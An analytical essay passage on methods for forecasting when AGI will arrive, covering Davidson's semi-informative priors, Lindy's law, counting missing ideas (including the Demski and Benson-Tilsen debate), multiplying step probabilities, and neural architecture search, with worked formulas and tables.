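He counts percentage increases in total effort because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. Another 10,000 researcher-years might well produce AGI when the field has done only 10,000, since they double the total, but probably won't after a million, when they add just 1%. Percentages also fit the research production function, so long as φ is below 1 and each 1% improvement in AI technology is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI.

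To set the first-trial probability for the first kind of trial, he assumes that his 1/300 a year would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average rate for American research. He puts the growth of AI research at 11%, based mainly on the number of peer-reviewed papers. At that rate, one year of AI research contains as many 1% rises as about 2.5 years in an average field. The 64 failed years then count as 159 and the 16 years to 2036 as 40, so the formula gives a probability of 40/498, or 8%. He can leave out λ because duplicated work would slow AI and the fields he compares it with in the same proportion.

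For compute, he has to compare the effect of a larger training run with that of more research. OpenAI had found that better methods cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This gives a chance of about 10% by 2036. His central estimate is 15% because he averages this result with three others based on the amount of computation in brains and in evolution. Two of those three start counting only from when training runs reached a certain size, a few years before 2020, so they include hardly any failures.

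| Kind of trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start to the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine these chances of AGI by 2036, Davidson gives each kind of trial a starting weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then lowers the weight of any version that made AGI likely by 2020. For example, suppose a forecaster starts with equal weight on probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 for the first year. After 64 years without success, the weights become 7%, 36% and 56%, because so many failures would be unlikely if 1/10 were right. Davidson's overall estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

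Some of his spending assumptions are already out of date. He used $100 million as a cautious guess at the cost of the largest training run by 2036, and $100 billion as an aggressive one. GPT-3, the largest run he knew of, had cost about $4.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, so at least one run probably cost more than $100 million unless OpenAI divided the money among five or more. His combined estimate uses $1 billion, which laboratories may also have passed, though they do not publish the cost of single runs. Nobody seems close to a $100 billion run, which would take about a seventh of what the four largest data-center companies plan to invest in 2026.

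Because spending reached $100 million early, laboratories got through many of the trials Davidson had expected by 2036 within the first few years, without producing AGI. The early spending does not in itself make AGI by 2036 more likely. The chance rises only if spending keeps growing beyond what he assumed, and even then the effect is modest. In the calculation based on OpenAI's finding, spending a thousand times as much raises the chance from 7% to 13%.

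### What a boom adds

When total researcher-years grow by 11% in a year, the year contains about 10.5 trials, since 1.01 multiplied by itself 10.5 times is 1.11. Growth of 25% gives about 22 trials. If the model is right, a lasting boom that raises growth from 11% to 25% roughly doubles how fast the field gets through the possibilities.

It takes a long time to reach that speed, however. A hiring boom immediately raises the number of people at work, but the total research done so far also includes everything that earlier researchers did. Suppose the number of researchers has grown by 11% a year for decades and then starts growing by 25%. The first year of the boom contains about 11 trials, the fifth 16 and the tenth 20. The ten years contain 160 trials instead of 105. With Davidson's central inputs and a boom that starts at the end of 2026, the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 5.0%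 to 7.4%.

When growth slows, the annual chance of success falls, even if nobody leaves the field. Suppose the number of researchers stops rising after growing 11% a year for a long time. They still do the same amount of work each year, but it adds a smaller and smaller percentage to the total done so far. The first year after growth stops contains about ten trials, the tenth about five and the twentieth three or four. Each trial also has a slightly lower chance of success than the one before, because there have been more failures.

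The effect becomes extreme over a long period. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of AI researchers grows by 12.9% a year until about 2100 and then stays constant. AGI then has a 40% chance of taking more than 150 years from the start of the field, and a 31% chance of taking more than 10,000 years. So if rapid growth ends without AGI, there is about a three in four chance under this model that AGI will not arrive for thousands of years. The growth would have to end at some point, since 12.9% a year until 2100 would require about 360 million AI researchers.

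I would not take the 10,000-year figure literally, and the model leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do the research. But the general point matters to anyone who expects funding growth to slow around 2030, because multiplying today's annual chance by 30 assumes that today's growth will continue for 30 years.

### The argument from fast-growing inputs

The researcher Carl Shulman used similar reasoning in an interview to argue that the chance of AGI is unusually high in these years. He said that developers had been increasing the compute used for machine learning about four times as fast as during most of the history of AI, so they were passing through the amounts that AGI might need much faster than before. Suppose the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten tenfold increases in compute. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the chance of AGI is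 about 5% a year at first. At a quarter of that speed, it is a little over 1%.

Nobody needs to know how AGI will work to make this argument. It also explains why someone can expect AGI either fairly soon or much later, without thinking the years in between are as likely. If the growth stops after four of the ten factors of ten, there is a 60% chance that developers will not have reached the right amount. In that case, they will approach it very slowly.

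But the argument holds only if every necessary input is growing. If AGI needs new ideas about intelligence, the scarce input may be people who can come up with them, and the boom has probably added few such people.

Davidson's estimate depends heavily on how fast the relevant research grows. With his central first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.9% if researcher-years grow by 11% a year and 11% if they grow by 21%. If the kind of research that matters grows by only 3% a year, the chance is 3.2%, which is lower than his estimate from calendar years. In that case, the boom in AI research doesn't raise the chance of AGI, and someone who counts all AI researchers will overestimate that chance by more than a factor of two.

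Defenders of the inputs argument sometimes appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He observed that general methods that use growing compute have repeatedly beaten programs that relied on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. His observation is about which kind of idea succeeds. Somebody still had to invent the general methods, so some readers are wrong to conclude from this that compute matters and clever ideas don't.

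More compute probably helps people find such ideas, since they can test more of them and notice effects that appear only in larger models. Shulman's argument therefore seems strong for designs close to today's LLMs. It is much weaker for a design nobody has thought of yet, because researchers cannot test it.

### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's estimate is much shorter than Davidson's, although it also starts from the time that has passed. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Applied to the gap between two breakthroughs, it rests on the idea that today could be any point in the gap. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the second half, in which case the wait ahead is shorter than the wait so far. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter, in which case the wait ahead is at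 most a third of the wait so far. In general, if t years have passed since the last breakthrough,

chance that the next one comes within s years = s / (t + s)

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applies this to the argument that AGI is distant because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For something as revolutionary as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. Three to five years is also roughly how long people who think LLMs are enough expect AGI to take. He concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to stop worrying about AGI in the next few years.

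The same formula works for the other landmarks in his history of AI. The table shows how many years after 2026 the next breakthrough of each size would come.

| A breakthrough as large as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
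| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

The median ranges from two to 70 years, depending on which past breakthrough the missing one resembles. Lindy's law provides no basis for that choice. Alexander leaves out the last row because the brain is itself a neural network, which is an argument about how intelligence works, not about elapsed time.

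His own landmarks provide a small test of the rule. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median of nine more years until the next landmark, but the wait was 34. In 2013, three years after his date for deep learning, it would have given three more years, and the transformer took four. Two cases prove little, and any rule of this kind is too optimistic early in a gap and too pessimistic late in it, so it matters whether today is a random point in the gap. People tend to ask about the next paradigm when the current one has just become famous, which is likely to be early in the gap. On the other hand, it usually takes a few years to recognize a breakthrough, and the successor to the transformer may already be in a paper that few people have read.

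Laplace's rule turns into Lindy's law when the trials become very short, so Lindy's law has the same weakness. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody would expect it to last only one more month, because we know how long buildings usually last. Similarly, before any time had passed, we had reason to expect that a revolution as large as the transformer would take more than a few months. Davidson also considers half a virtual success about as reasonable as a whole one. Switching from one to half would by itself move Alexander's median for the next transformer from nine years to 27, and the 25% point from three years to seven.

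To the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made, Alexander replies that the number of researchers usually grows enough to keep the time between advances about constant. He regards Lindy's law as giving an upper limit on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast and AI systems will soon add to it. This is too confident, because the gaps will stay constant only if the number of researchers keeps growing, including those looking for something other than a better LLM. The next revolution as large as the transformer also may not be the one that AGI requires.

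His numbers are so far from Davidson's because the two men start counting in different years and use different values of X in the same formula. Lindy's law is Davidson's formula with X set to 1, so that elapsed time is the only reason to expect a long wait. If the count starts in 2017, there have been nine failed years, and the chance of success within three more is 3/12, or 25%. Starting in 1956 lowers the chance to 3/73, or 4%, and also setting X to 300 lowers it to 3/372, or 0.8%. The two men could agree on every fact about the history of AI and still differ by a factor of 30, because he is forecasting the next large advance and Davidson is forecasting the end of a project that began in 1956.

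### How much the other assumptions matter

The starting date has much less influence in Davidson's model than in Lindy's law. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.8% if the count starts in 2000, when a very rich buyer could first afford a computer with roughly the power of a brain. It is 2.3% if the count starts in 1650, when philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols. The count could arguably start in 5000 BC, since people already wanted to automate their work then, and this lowers the chance to 0.2%. But a year of the Bronze Age should not count as much as a year of modern research. If each year is weighted by the technological progress made in it, the chance with a 5000 BC start is 3.1%.

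The assumption of a constant chance per trial is false, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. The annual chance of success is then very low in the early decades, rises to a peak and slowly declines. When he gave this version and the original the same chance of success in the first 100 years, their annual chances differed by less than a factor of two after about 50 years. A related version, in which researchers can work on the parts in any order, gives a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036 with two parts and 6.9% with 100. Both figures are higher than the original 4.2% because the model moves probability from the early years, which have already passed, to later ones.

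This is reassuring only to someone who has no idea how many steps are left. The model describes a person who has been isolated since 1956 and receives one report a year, giving the number of researchers, the amount of compute and the fact that AGI does not exist yet. This person would not know that LLMs exist, so their forecast would not change in response to the ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath results of 2026, or even to convincing proof that LLMs can never become AGI.

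Davidson acknowledged this omission in 2021, when it made his near-term figures too high because AI systems were obviously far from AGI. He suggested that readers who felt sure of this should assume there would be no AGI by 2025, which lowers his combined estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Five years later, the omitted evidence mostly supports a higher estimate. A forecaster who has seen the progress since then has good reason to go well above 4.6%, though one who thinks LLMs lack an essential idea will raise the estimate less.

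Knowing what is still missing can change the estimate more than any of the other choices. Suppose AGI has several independent parts, and we apply Laplace's optimistic rule to each, counting from 1956. If we know that one part was still missing in 2020, the chance of completing AGI by 2036 is 20%, as before. With two missing parts it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. The proportional drop is smaller by 2120, when the chances are 61%, 37% and 22%. Because the calculation treats the parts as unrelated, the chance of solving the last three would be the same even if researchers had already solved the other 997 of 1,000. Success with some parts would probably make the others look easier, so each additional missing part would lower the chance by less than these figures suggest.

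## Estimating what remains by counting missing ideas

A forecaster can estimate how long the search for AGI will take by counting missing ideas. The forecaster lists the important ideas of the past, calculates the average time between them, and multiplies it by the number of ideas still missing, which has to be judged because the historical record doesn't supply it. If an important idea has arrived every five years and three are missing, the wait should be about 15 years. Unlike a forecast based only on years of failure, this method takes account of what researchers learned in those years.

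### The Median Group's model

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, listed the technical insights behind current AI and recorded who discovered each one. According to *More Insight Timelines*, the list goes back to China's Han dynasty, presumably because mathematicians there could already solve simultaneous equations by elimination. The group also built an interactive model based on the list. A user guesses what percentage of the necessary insights researchers already have, and the model calculates how long the rest will take.

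Epoch AI describes the calculation in a review of forecasts. The Median Group took the insights that it judged at least as significant as the long short-term memory network, the transformer's predecessor. It then fitted a straight line to their number since 1945, which amounts to assuming that researchers find equally many every year. If they needed t years to find a fraction f of the insights, the remaining wait is

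t × (1 − f) / f

From 1945 to 2018 is 73 years. Counting only insights from that period, someone who thought in 2018 that researchers had 90% of what AGI needs would expect to wait another eight years. At 80% the wait is 18 years, at 50% it is 73, and at 10% it is 657. Two people who put the figure at 80% and 90% both think the search is nearly over, but their expected waits differ by about a factor of two.

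Users who don't want to commit to one percentage can choose a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail. In its simplest form, the chance that AGI needs more than m times as many insights as researchers have found is 1/m^α, where a small α (alpha) makes very large totals likely. With a constant rate of discovery, this gives

chance of AGI within s years = 1 − (t / (t + s))^α

When α is 1, this is Lindy's law again. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) includes a 2013 estimate by Fallenstein and Mennen, who applied a Pareto distribution directly to the age of the field. They put that age at 60 years and got a median of about 60 more years until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent.

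The Median Group's model gives much lower probabilities of AGI. Epoch AI reports them as 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. The next table applies the formula from 2018 onwards, with t at 73 years.

| α | Chance that AGI needs over twice the insights found by 2018 | AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14% | 30% | 53% | 2091 |
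| 0.5 | 71% | 7% | 17% | 31% | 2237 |
| 0.23 | 85% | 3% | 8% | 16% | about 3430 |

The last row comes close to Epoch AI's figures, some of which Epoch AI interpolated. All three rows use the same history, so the 1,300-year gap between the medians comes entirely from α. An α of 0.23 also implies a 59% chance that AGI needs more than ten times as many insights as researchers had found by 2018. A list of past discoveries can't show whether that estimate is reasonable. Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each one, and gave this one 3%.

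*New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the main assumption of a later revision, that AI progress depends on "accumulating insights", meaning advances that make AI more capable without using more resources. The revision is meant to separate these insights from the effect of more compute, because it assumes that compute alone will not be enough. The model is therefore nearly useless for deciding whether scaling will fail, though it can help people who already think it will. Insights are also hard to separate from compute in practice. For example, much of the transformer's value came from being easy to train on many chips at once, so its contribution grew with spending.

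Epoch AI notes that the straight line is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. The number of AI researchers rose enormously between 1945 and 2018, so if discoveries arrived at a steady rate, the two effects must have roughly cancelled out. In that case, the rate would fall once the field stopped growing. The calculation has no input for the number of researchers, so a boom cannot shorten the estimated wait unless the user adjusts the rate by hand.

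### Ideas found one after another

The method becomes clearer with a small number of large ideas. Suppose AGI needs k more ideas, each takes τ (tau) years on average, and researchers can't start on one until they have the one before. If the chance of finding the current idea is the same every year, its waiting time has an average of τ and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, that is also τ. For independent waits, the averages add up and so do the squares of the standard deviations. The whole search therefore has

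average = kτ

standard deviation = √k × τ

With τ at five years, the results are:

| Missing ideas | Average wait | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 10 years | 7 years | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 15 years | 9 years | 8% | 32% |
| 4 | 20 years | 10 years | 2% | 14% |
| 6 | 30 years | 12 years | 0.1% | 2% |

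Two forecasters who agree on how fast research goes can still put the chance of AGI within ten years at 86% and 2%, because one thinks a single idea is missing and the other thinks six are.

Whether ignorance of k matters more than luck depends on how spread out the plausible values of k are. The total variance is τ² times the sum of the average of k (the part due to luck) and the variance of k (the part due to ignorance). If k is equally likely to be one or six, luck alone gives a standard deviation of 9.4 years and ignorance alone gives 12.5. If k is equally likely to be any whole number from one to six, luck still gives 9.4 years but ignorance gives only 8.5. If the range is one to 12, ignorance gives 17 years and luck 13. Uncertainty about τ widens the spread further, especially when many ideas are missing.

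The wait also depends on whether the ideas have to be found one after another. If six teams could look for the six ideas at the same time without slowing each other down, the average wait would fall from 30 years to about 12. That is still longer than the five-year average for a single idea, because the search lasts until the last team has finished.

### What people have guessed

Several researchers have estimated how much is missing, but few have said how many ideas that is. The first three guesses in this table are from AI Impacts' list.

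| Date | Who | What they thought remained | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the field | A general theory of intelligence, then a machine based on it | 1–50 years for the theory and 10–15 for the machine |
| 2007 | Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur | Shortcuts that other researchers had overlooked | Under 10 years, probably under 5 |
| 2009 | Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind | Specific work in neuroscience and AI | 2028 on average |
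| March 2025 | Thane Ruthenis | A few insights, perhaps only a slight change to LLMs | 5–15 years |
| 2025 | Abram Demski | One or two major changes in training, if those are enough | 30% by 2030 |
| 2025 | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Several deep ideas about how minds work | Under 4% by 2030 from current laboratory work |

Voss was wrong. Legg repeated his forecast in 2012, and it still has two years left. Solomonoff's range is so wide that it allows the theory to arrive as late as 2035.

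Ruthenis said he had estimated how many new ideas were needed and how large each would be, and he could not see the search taking 50 years. At five years per idea, his range corresponds to one to three missing ideas. A reader who otherwise gave his picture about a 70% chance of being right thought decades were also plausible and added that one breakthrough might not be enough. The two were looking at the same systems, and neither could check the other's count.

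Rather than count missing ideas, the economist Robin Hanson began asking experienced AI researchers in 2012 how far their own specialties had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Asking specialists about their own subject is a good idea because they know its unsolved problems better than a general forecaster does. But the 20 years before 2012 include almost none of the progress from deep learning, and it is hard to judge what percentage of the distance to human-level ability has been covered when nobody has reached it yet.

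These guesses can also change a great deal without much new evidence. Demski wrote that his views had depended heavily on whom he had spoken to last. After talking to Benson-Tilsen, he expected superintelligence in decades, and after talking to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in less than ten years. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay said their views had moved in the opposite direction from most people's. In 2022 they could not imagine progress beyond GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, failing to lead straight to superintelligence, and by 2025 they could no longer see how it would lead there.

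### Demski and Benson-Tilsen

AI safety researchers Demski and Benson-Tilsen argued about how many ideas are missing and how big they are in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski began by giving about a 50% chance that AI able to do almost anything better than people would exist by around 2030.

Demski's main reason was that laboratories had changed their methods whenever the old ones approached a limit. A model that only imitates text can't become much better than the people who wrote it. In November 2022 ChatGPT showed what training on people's ratings could add. This raised the limit, since people can recognize a better answer than they can write. In September 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model showed the value of training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such training can in principle take a model beyond human ability. He therefore counted about one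 major change every two years, and he expected the changes to come faster as LLMs became more helpful to researchers.

Benson-Tilsen did not think changes of this kind were the missing ideas. He argued that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an extremely broad and long search, and that people have found few so far. His main example of what LLMs lack was the ability to form concepts independently. A child works out what a chair is largely without help and then attaches the word, while a language model mostly copies the concept from human writing. He attributed recent progress to extracting knowledge from a huge stock of human text, and said this source was already being used as fully as it could be.

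They also disagreed about how much faster such ideas could come. Benson-Tilsen thought that most researchers never have one, a lucky researcher has one, and a very rare genius has several, after years of struggling with the subject. He agreed that AI could speed up the search by taking over routine work, but thought it unlikely to do much more than double the speed. He also doubted that the large laboratories were working on the right problems, in which case making them three times as fast would achieve nothing.

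The formula for ideas in sequence shows where the two men differ. At Demski's rate of one change every two years, the chance of at least one change in five years is 92%, and the chance of at least two is 71%. By the end of the dialogue, he had lowered his estimate to about 30%, because he realized that his rate allowed for only one or two more changes before AI assistants would have to take over much of the research, and he was not sure that would be enough. So most of his doubt is about k, the number of missing ideas. Benson-Tilsen's figure of under 4% would follow from four or more missing ideas at five years each, though he gave no such numbers and his figure covers only what the laboratories are doing now.

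Demski's evidence for the rate is thin, because it consists of two changes 22 months apart. Benson-Tilsen has no better evidence for his view, which he described as essentially a prior, a belief held before looking at the evidence. He argued that piles of steel do not turn into bridges by themselves, and that nobody has shown that today's systems contain the main parts of the design. Demski objected that bridges become far more likely once people are trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen accepted this but replied that nobody can predict to within a few years when the first bridge will be finished without knowing what it takes to build one.

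Demski also argued that some of the "missing" ideas may already be in old papers, which would make the count of new ideas less important. He thinks AI research has suffered for decades because researchers could not turn their ideas into working systems. A professor's plan for a complete mind might take successive graduate students 30 years to build. An LLM that could find every published idea about intelligence, write the code and combine the results might not need any originality of its own. Demski gave this a 30% chance of leading to strongly superhuman AI within a few years of such tools working well. He imagined AI programming mostly working by 2027, and the share of Anthropic's code that Claude now writes suggests this part was not too optimistic.

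Benson-Tilsen also said that within a few years LLMs probably wouldn't invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the LLMs of 2025 after training on 1/300 as much data. The FrontierMath scores of 2026 barely test the first of these, since people posed the problems.

### How large is an idea?

Benson-Tilsen's rare insights and Demski's two-year changes cannot be counted as the same unit. A list has the same problem if it gives backpropagation and a minor improvement to it equal weight. *More Insight Timelines* suggests also judging how important each insight is relative to the others, but those judgments would be about as subjective as the original guess.

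Even the transformer is hard to count as a set number of ideas. Researchers had used attention, the mechanism that lets a network draw on distant parts of a text, for translation three years earlier. The transformer's inventors extended it and combined it with several other techniques. A forecaster could reasonably count all this as one idea or as five. Either count works if the forecaster treats past and future ideas the same way, because five small ideas in the time of one large one give the same rate of progress. People probably don't count consistently, since they know the detailed history of past ideas but know a missing one only by a name, such as "continual learning".

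Thomas Kwa's example of a contest to train a small language model faster suggests that the ideas being counted can be very small. Twenty-one improvements made training 15 times faster, an average gain of about 14% each, and they affected nearly every part of the system. Kwa was answering Ruthenis, who had argued that inventors did not get the airplane by gradually modifying carriages, and that small steps work only when every intermediate design is useful too. Kwa replied that steady progress requires only many separate places to improve, which most technologies offer.

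The contest measured efficiency, since participants had to reach the same prediction error in less time. It doesn't show whether small changes can add up to a new ability. The improvements that Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* picks out are also gains in efficiency. FlashAttention (2022) uses memory better and speculative decoding (2023) produces answers faster, and both made models cheaper to run. Lower running costs let developers build larger models or give them more practice, which has often led to new abilities, but learning on the job may need more than that.

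Another argument in the debate about Ruthenis's essay puts a rough limit on how much a single idea has contributed so far. When transformers replaced earlier networks, the yearly improvement in language models' prediction error changed by less than a factor of two. If AI barely improved for eight years and a single discovery then took it the rest of the way to AGI within a year, the rate would have to jump about eightfold. Such a jump is possible but has no precedent in the history of language models. This history is weaker evidence against a slower transition, in which a new design takes several years to overtake LLMs.

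If large ideas really consist of many small ones, the total wait is easier to predict. Suppose each of six ideas breaks up into four parts averaging 15 months each, still found in sequence. The average wait stays at 30 years, but the standard deviation halves from 12 years to six, because good and bad luck even out more over 24 parts than over six. If several teams can also work on different parts at once, the wait gets shorter, and a boom that adds teams does more to speed up the search.

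Demski thinks AI is a field where small steps work. A programmer can often make a typical algorithm 10 or 100 times faster with a few changes, while a rocket engineer may make only a few significant improvements in a career. He gave three reasons for such differences: how much effort people have already put in, whether related technologies are improving, and how easily researchers can test an idea. AI does well on all three, particularly the last, because researchers can try something and see whether it works. But testing is this easy only for ideas that show results quickly. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that laboratories test their methods mainly on short tasks, while evolution tested whole lifetimes, so their experiments would miss a method that shows its benefits only after years of learning.

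Hindsight makes both halves of the count unreliable. A list of past insights contains the ideas that turned out to matter, so a list made in 2000 would probably have left out the long short-term memory network, which few people valued at the time. For the same reason, any list is likely to include too few insights from its latest years, which makes the rate of discovery look lower than it is. A list based on today's AI also omits the insights behind methods that fell out of favor, such as expert systems, although a future design might use some of those insights.

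A list of missing ideas can only contain gaps that somebody has noticed. An audience member at a live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen argued that such a list will therefore be too short, since solving each problem will reveal another. Demski answered that developers can keep trying until they have solved them all. That is true, but each additional problem takes time. The list can also be too long, if an item such as generalization turns out to need no fundamental discovery.

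### Multiplying the steps

Some forecasters estimate the chance that each necessary step happens by a certain date, then multiply those chances together. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for ten steps. It was an entry in a contest whose judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Transformative AGI here means AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies already use on a large scale. The last column of the table shows a variation that halves the chance of failure at every step.

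| Step by 2043, if the earlier ones succeed | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Half the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | 70% |
| AI costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 58% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 80% |
| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% | 73% |
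| Regulation does not stop it | 70% | 85% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not stop it | 70% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not stop it | 95% | 97.5% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 12% |

The variation raises the result thirtyfold, although no single number in the last column looks extreme. With ten factors, a moderate bias in the same direction in each one produces a very large error in the product.

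Correlation between the steps is the most likely source of such a bias. Suppose AGI takes five steps and is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true would give each step a 50% chance and might multiply these to get 3% for all five. The true chance is 30%, because success at the first step is strong evidence that AGI is easy. After that success, the second step has an 82% chance, and each later step has about a 90% chance if the ones before it succeed. Multiplying gives the right answer only with these conditional chances, and people find it hard to imagine success at several difficult steps and raise their estimates enough.

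Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. They meant their estimates to be conditional and assumed, for instance, that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. They also argued that some correlations lower the result, since a country that sees a rival about to get AGI may be more willing to go to war, and frightened voters may demand regulation. They are right that dependence between steps can either raise or lower the result.

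Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seem to treat their software and cost steps as too independent, however. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would need less practice to acquire a skill, so success at the first step should make success at the second much more likely than 40%. It would probably need less computing too. The 16% for cost also depends on their estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations per second. Davidson and Houlden used a figure of 10^24 calculations for a lifetime of human learning, which implies about 10^15 per second over 30 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. If the brain needs 100,000 times less computing than they think, those computers were already cheap enough.

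Most of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's pessimism has little to do with missing ideas. It rests partly on requirements for robots and low cost, but AGI defined as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task does not need robots, and it could exist for years before it became cheap. They gave a 60% probability that the algorithms would be invented within 20 years. If four ideas were missing and each took an average of five years to find, the probability would be 57%.

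## Searching by computer, and evolution as an outer bound

These estimates assume that people have to find the missing ideas, but computers can also search for AI designs by trying large numbers of them. If that works for AGI, laboratories can turn money into discoveries without hiring or training anyone, and a shortage of original researchers matters much less.

### How architecture search works

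Researchers have used computers to design neural networks since at least the late 1980s, but the method, neural architecture search, attracted wide attention only after a 2017 paper by two Google researchers. As White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, describe it, a typical search goes like this:

1. Researchers choose the building blocks, which are mathematical operations on the data, and the ways in which a program may connect them. Every design that these rules allow belongs to the search space.
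2. The program picks a design from the space.
3. It trains the design, often at a reduced size or for a short time to save compute.
4. It scores the trained network on examples that it did not use for training.
5. It uses the scores to pick the next design, and carries on until the compute budget runs out.

Programs differ mainly in the last step. Some imitate evolution by keeping the best designs and changing them slightly at random. Others train a second network to propose designs. The simplest pick every design at random, without using earlier scores, and return the one that scored best.

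The number of possible designs grows very quickly. *DARTS* (2018), a well-known search method, builds image-recognition networks by stacking copies of two small units called cells. Each cell has two inputs and four further points, each of which takes data from two of the inputs or earlier points. The first point has one possible pair of sources, the second has three, the third six and the fourth ten, which makes 180 combinations. Each of the eight connections also uses one of seven operations, which gives 7^8, or about 5.8 million, further combinations. Together these allow about 10^9 possible cells, and choosing two cells gives about 10^18 networks.

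| Search space | Number of possible designs |
|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 423,624 |
| DARTS | 2.4 × 10^11 or 10^18 |
| NASNet | 7.1 × 10^16 or 10^35 |
| NSE | 1.4 × 10^110 |

The lower figures for DARTS and NASNet, and the figure for NSE, come from *Evolving Search Space for Neural Architecture Search* (2020). The two counts of NASNet differ by a factor of more than 10^18. Such differences presumably come from counting conventions, such as whether a network that can be drawn in two ways counts twice.

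### Why random search did so well

The size of a space is a poor guide to how hard it is to search. If 5% of the designs are good, 60 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one good one, whether the space contains a million designs or 10^110.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) showed that many popular spaces were like this. They gave random search about as much compute as DARTS used, and stopped training unpromising designs early. On a language test, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search method. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On an image recognition test, random search had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS still did better. But when Li and Talwalkar had all the candidates share one set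 of trained weights instead of training each separately, random search set a new record for architecture search on the language test.

They also looked at 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods, and found that none supplied everything needed to repeat the work exactly. Researchers had spent years on increasingly complicated methods without properly comparing them with a very simple one.

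Random search did well because people had already done most of the design work. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoML-Zero* that researchers had filled the usual search spaces with good solutions by using building blocks that experts had designed. In their own search, programs could instead combine 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, none of them a concept from machine learning. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from mistakes, and all three started out empty.

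In this space, good programs for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10^12. Real and colleagues therefore used evolution. At each step, the computer deleted the oldest program in a population, picked a few programs at random, and added a copy of the best one with a small random change. This process rediscovered a two-layer neural network that learns by gradient descent. In later experiments, it also found refinements already in use, such as averaging a network's weights over time.

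That is probably the best evidence that a computer can find a fundamental idea without being given it. But the tasks were tiny, and in the experiment that produced the two-layer network, neural networks had supplied the right answers, so a neural network was a natural solution. Each test also took very little computation. A single processor core could check up to 10,000 programs a second. At that speed, 1,000 cores would check over 4 × 10^12 programs in five days, enough to find, by luck alone, something that occurs once in 10^12 programs. If each test instead took six hours on an AI chip, 10^12 tests would occupy ten million chips for 68 years.

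### Scores that guide the search

Whether partial progress raises the score can matter even more than the share of designs that work. Suppose a design has 20 parts, each with ten options and only one right choice, so one combination in 10^20 is entirely right. If the score improves with each part that is right, a program can settle the parts one at a time and finish within 200 tests. If the score stays flat until all 20 are right, the program needs about 5 × 10^19 tests on average.

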